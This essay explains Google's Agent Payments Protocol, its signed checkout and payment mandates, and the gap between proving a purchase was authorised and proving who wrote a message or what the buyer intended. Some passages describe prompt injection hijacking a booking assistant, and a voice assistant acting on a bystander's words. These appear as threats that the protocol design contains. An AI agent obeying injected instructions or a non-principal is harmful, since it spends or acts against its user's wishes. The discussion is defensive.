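Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases made by agents. It uses signed files called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant what an agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may spend. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

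If Alice is present, she sees the final offer and signs the closed mandates herself. If she instead wants her assistant to book a room at one of three hotels for at most $200 while she sleeps, a screen that no language model controls shows her these conditions. She signs open mandates that contain the conditions and the assistant's public key, so that no other agent can use the mandates. When the assistant finds a room, the hotel signs an offer with the price and terms, and the assistant signs closed mandates tied to the hash of that offer. The hotel checks that the hash matches its offer and that the offer meets the conditions in Alice's checkout mandate.

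AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires a merchant to treat any condition it doesn't recognise as unmet. The merchant can also ask the person to return and approve the purchase herself. The protocol assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take control of an agent, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked assistant could still pick the worst of the three hotels, but it couldn't pay more than $200 or book any other hotel.

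Separate mandates also protect Alice's bargaining position. In the earlier chain, the hotel can see that the travel agent may spend $200, so it has a reason to ask $199 for its $180 room. With AP2, the spending limit goes to the companies that handle the payment, and the hotel sees the limit only if it processes its own payments.

But AP2 would cover only part of Alice's chain. Its specification leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it has no rules for how her assistant could pass $200 of its authority to the travel agent. It also deals with purchases, so a free hold would need a new type of mandate.

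### Authorisation, authorship and intention

Suppose the chain is complete and the travel agent adds a note: "Alice has wanted to stay with you for years, and she'll be there by eight." The tokens prove that Alice allowed an agent to book a room, but not who wrote the note or whether it is true.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose a way to establish where such a text came from. The company that runs an agent computes a hash of each output and signs it with a key the agent can't reach. If the note causes a dispute, the hotel can prove that the travel company's system released exactly those words. The signature would be just as valid if a prompt injection had made the agent write them.

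Liu and Yu also prefer that two companies both sign the link between them, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge it. If only the receiving company signed, a thief with the travel company's key could invent a booking and attach it to Alice's assistant. In a small local test, the two-signature design verified all 30 genuine tasks and rejected a false claim made with only the receiving company's key. It added about 42 milliseconds to tasks that took 771 milliseconds without it.

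Even the first assistant in the chain may be wrong about whose words it is acting on. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that assistants designed for one user can treat another person's speech as that user's own. If Alice's brother tells the smart speaker in her kitchen to find a hotel in Porto, every later signature could be genuine even though Alice never asked for anything.

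A valid signature also doesn't prove that an agent still has the authority to act. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can sign correctly after its principal's authority has changed, or for a payment that differs from the one a person approved. The authors' company, ChainIT, proposes checking authority at the moment of payment and setting aside the money first, which would also prevent the three $200 agents from overspending. When a payment needs a person's approval, that person approves a hash of its exact details, including the recipient and amount, so changing the hotel or the price would void the approval. The paper describes the system's design but doesn't test it.

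Suppose Alice approved the hash of this booking with her fingerprint. If the hash covered only the room and price, her approval would provide no evidence about the note. If it also covered the note, the hotel would know that she had approved a file containing those words, but not whether she had read them. The hotel also couldn't tell whether the feelings in the note were hers, or what several agents had dropped or changed on the way.

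The hotel also can't use her spending limit to infer how much she wants the room. She may have chosen $500 because flights to Porto are expensive, or because she doesn't trust her assistant with more. If the assistant has had rooms held at five hotels and she is equally likely to choose any of them, each hotel has a 20% chance of being chosen, however good the proof that she authorised the hold.

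The promise to arrive by eight has the same problem. The tokens cover booking a room but not when Alice will arrive, and she may not know about the promise. A court might hold her to the booking, but that doesn't help a receptionist decide whether to stay late. Authorisation, authorship and intention are separate facts, so Alice can authorise a booking without much wanting the room, and even if she badly wants it, she may never have seen the request.

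### How much of this was in use by late 2026

Few agents carried this kind of proof in 2026. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report that only about 22% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 46% ran them on shared access keys. When agents share a key, even the company running them may struggle to tell which one did something. Otsuka and colleagues also found no standard in use for verifying chains of several agents, which Alice's hotel would need. Surapani and colleagues found few documented systems in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person had delegated, and challenge them afterwards.

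Payment companies were still working out basic standards in October 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, published that month, reported that merchants, card issuers and card networks didn't routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, had released only a draft framework and was asking for comments. In April, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and the alliance's working groups were still working on it. AP2's published samples simulate the payment companies, so developers can try them without moving real money.

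Competing designs were another obstacle. Flanagan's December guide, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), identified two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised merchants not to wait for one payment protocol to win, because probably none would. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Until such efforts succeed, a small hotel that insists on proof may turn away genuine guests whose agents use a format it can't read.

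### A fresh approval as a sign of priority

Companies were also developing ways to bring people back into the process. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token had introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. Agents have no fingerprints, so a fresh approval is good evidence that a person was there. It might also signal priority. If the engineer's agent could have written to the hydrologist without her, but she chose to approve that message personally, he might conclude that it mattered more to her than her other messages.

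Alice's approval would be evidence of her preference only if she chose to give it when her agent didn't need it. In ChainIT's design, an agent works alone within its limits and needs a person's approval for exceptions, such as a new payee or a larger payment, so an approval shows that the request was unusual. If the hotel saw that Alice had personally approved a $600 room, it would learn that the price was above her agent's limit, but not that she preferred this hotel to others.

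Approvals also lose their meaning if people give them without thinking. Suppose the engineer's agent drafts 60 requests, of which 6 matter a great deal to her, and asks her to approve each one. When she considers a request properly, she approves it 90% of the time if it is one of those 6 and 10% of the time if it isn't.

| How she handles the 60 requests | Approvals | Share of approved requests that matter |
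|---|---|---|
| Considers all of them | about 11 | 50% |
| Considers half and approves the rest unread | about 35 | 16% |
| Approves all of them unread | 60 | 10% |

The signal loses most of its value if she stops reading half of the requests. If she approves them all unread, the hydrologist learns nothing from an approval, because the chance that a request matters is still 10%, as it was to begin with.

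Limiting her to two personal approvals a month would help, just as limiting the economists to two marks of special interest does. Her agent couldn't use up the approvals without her. The hydrologist can't observe whether she thought about her approval, but he can reason that she would be foolish to waste one. The service that checks her fingerprint could count the approvals, as long as she couldn't get more by opening accounts elsewhere.

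Security may call for the opposite. Otsuka and colleagues argue that asking people for consent can't keep pace with the number of actions autonomous agents take. The more often agents ask, the more likely people are to approve without reading. If the engineer uses the same button to confirm a software update and to tell the hydrologist that he comes first, she will probably press it out of habit, and he will have good reason to ignore her approval. Approvals that express priority should therefore be separate from routine security checks, and much rarer.

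These conclusions follow from signalling theory, not from experiments with people who use such buttons. Even a carefully considered approval, just like the engineer's forty minutes of writing, does not give anyone a reason to turn up, so the hotel may still want a deposit from Alice.
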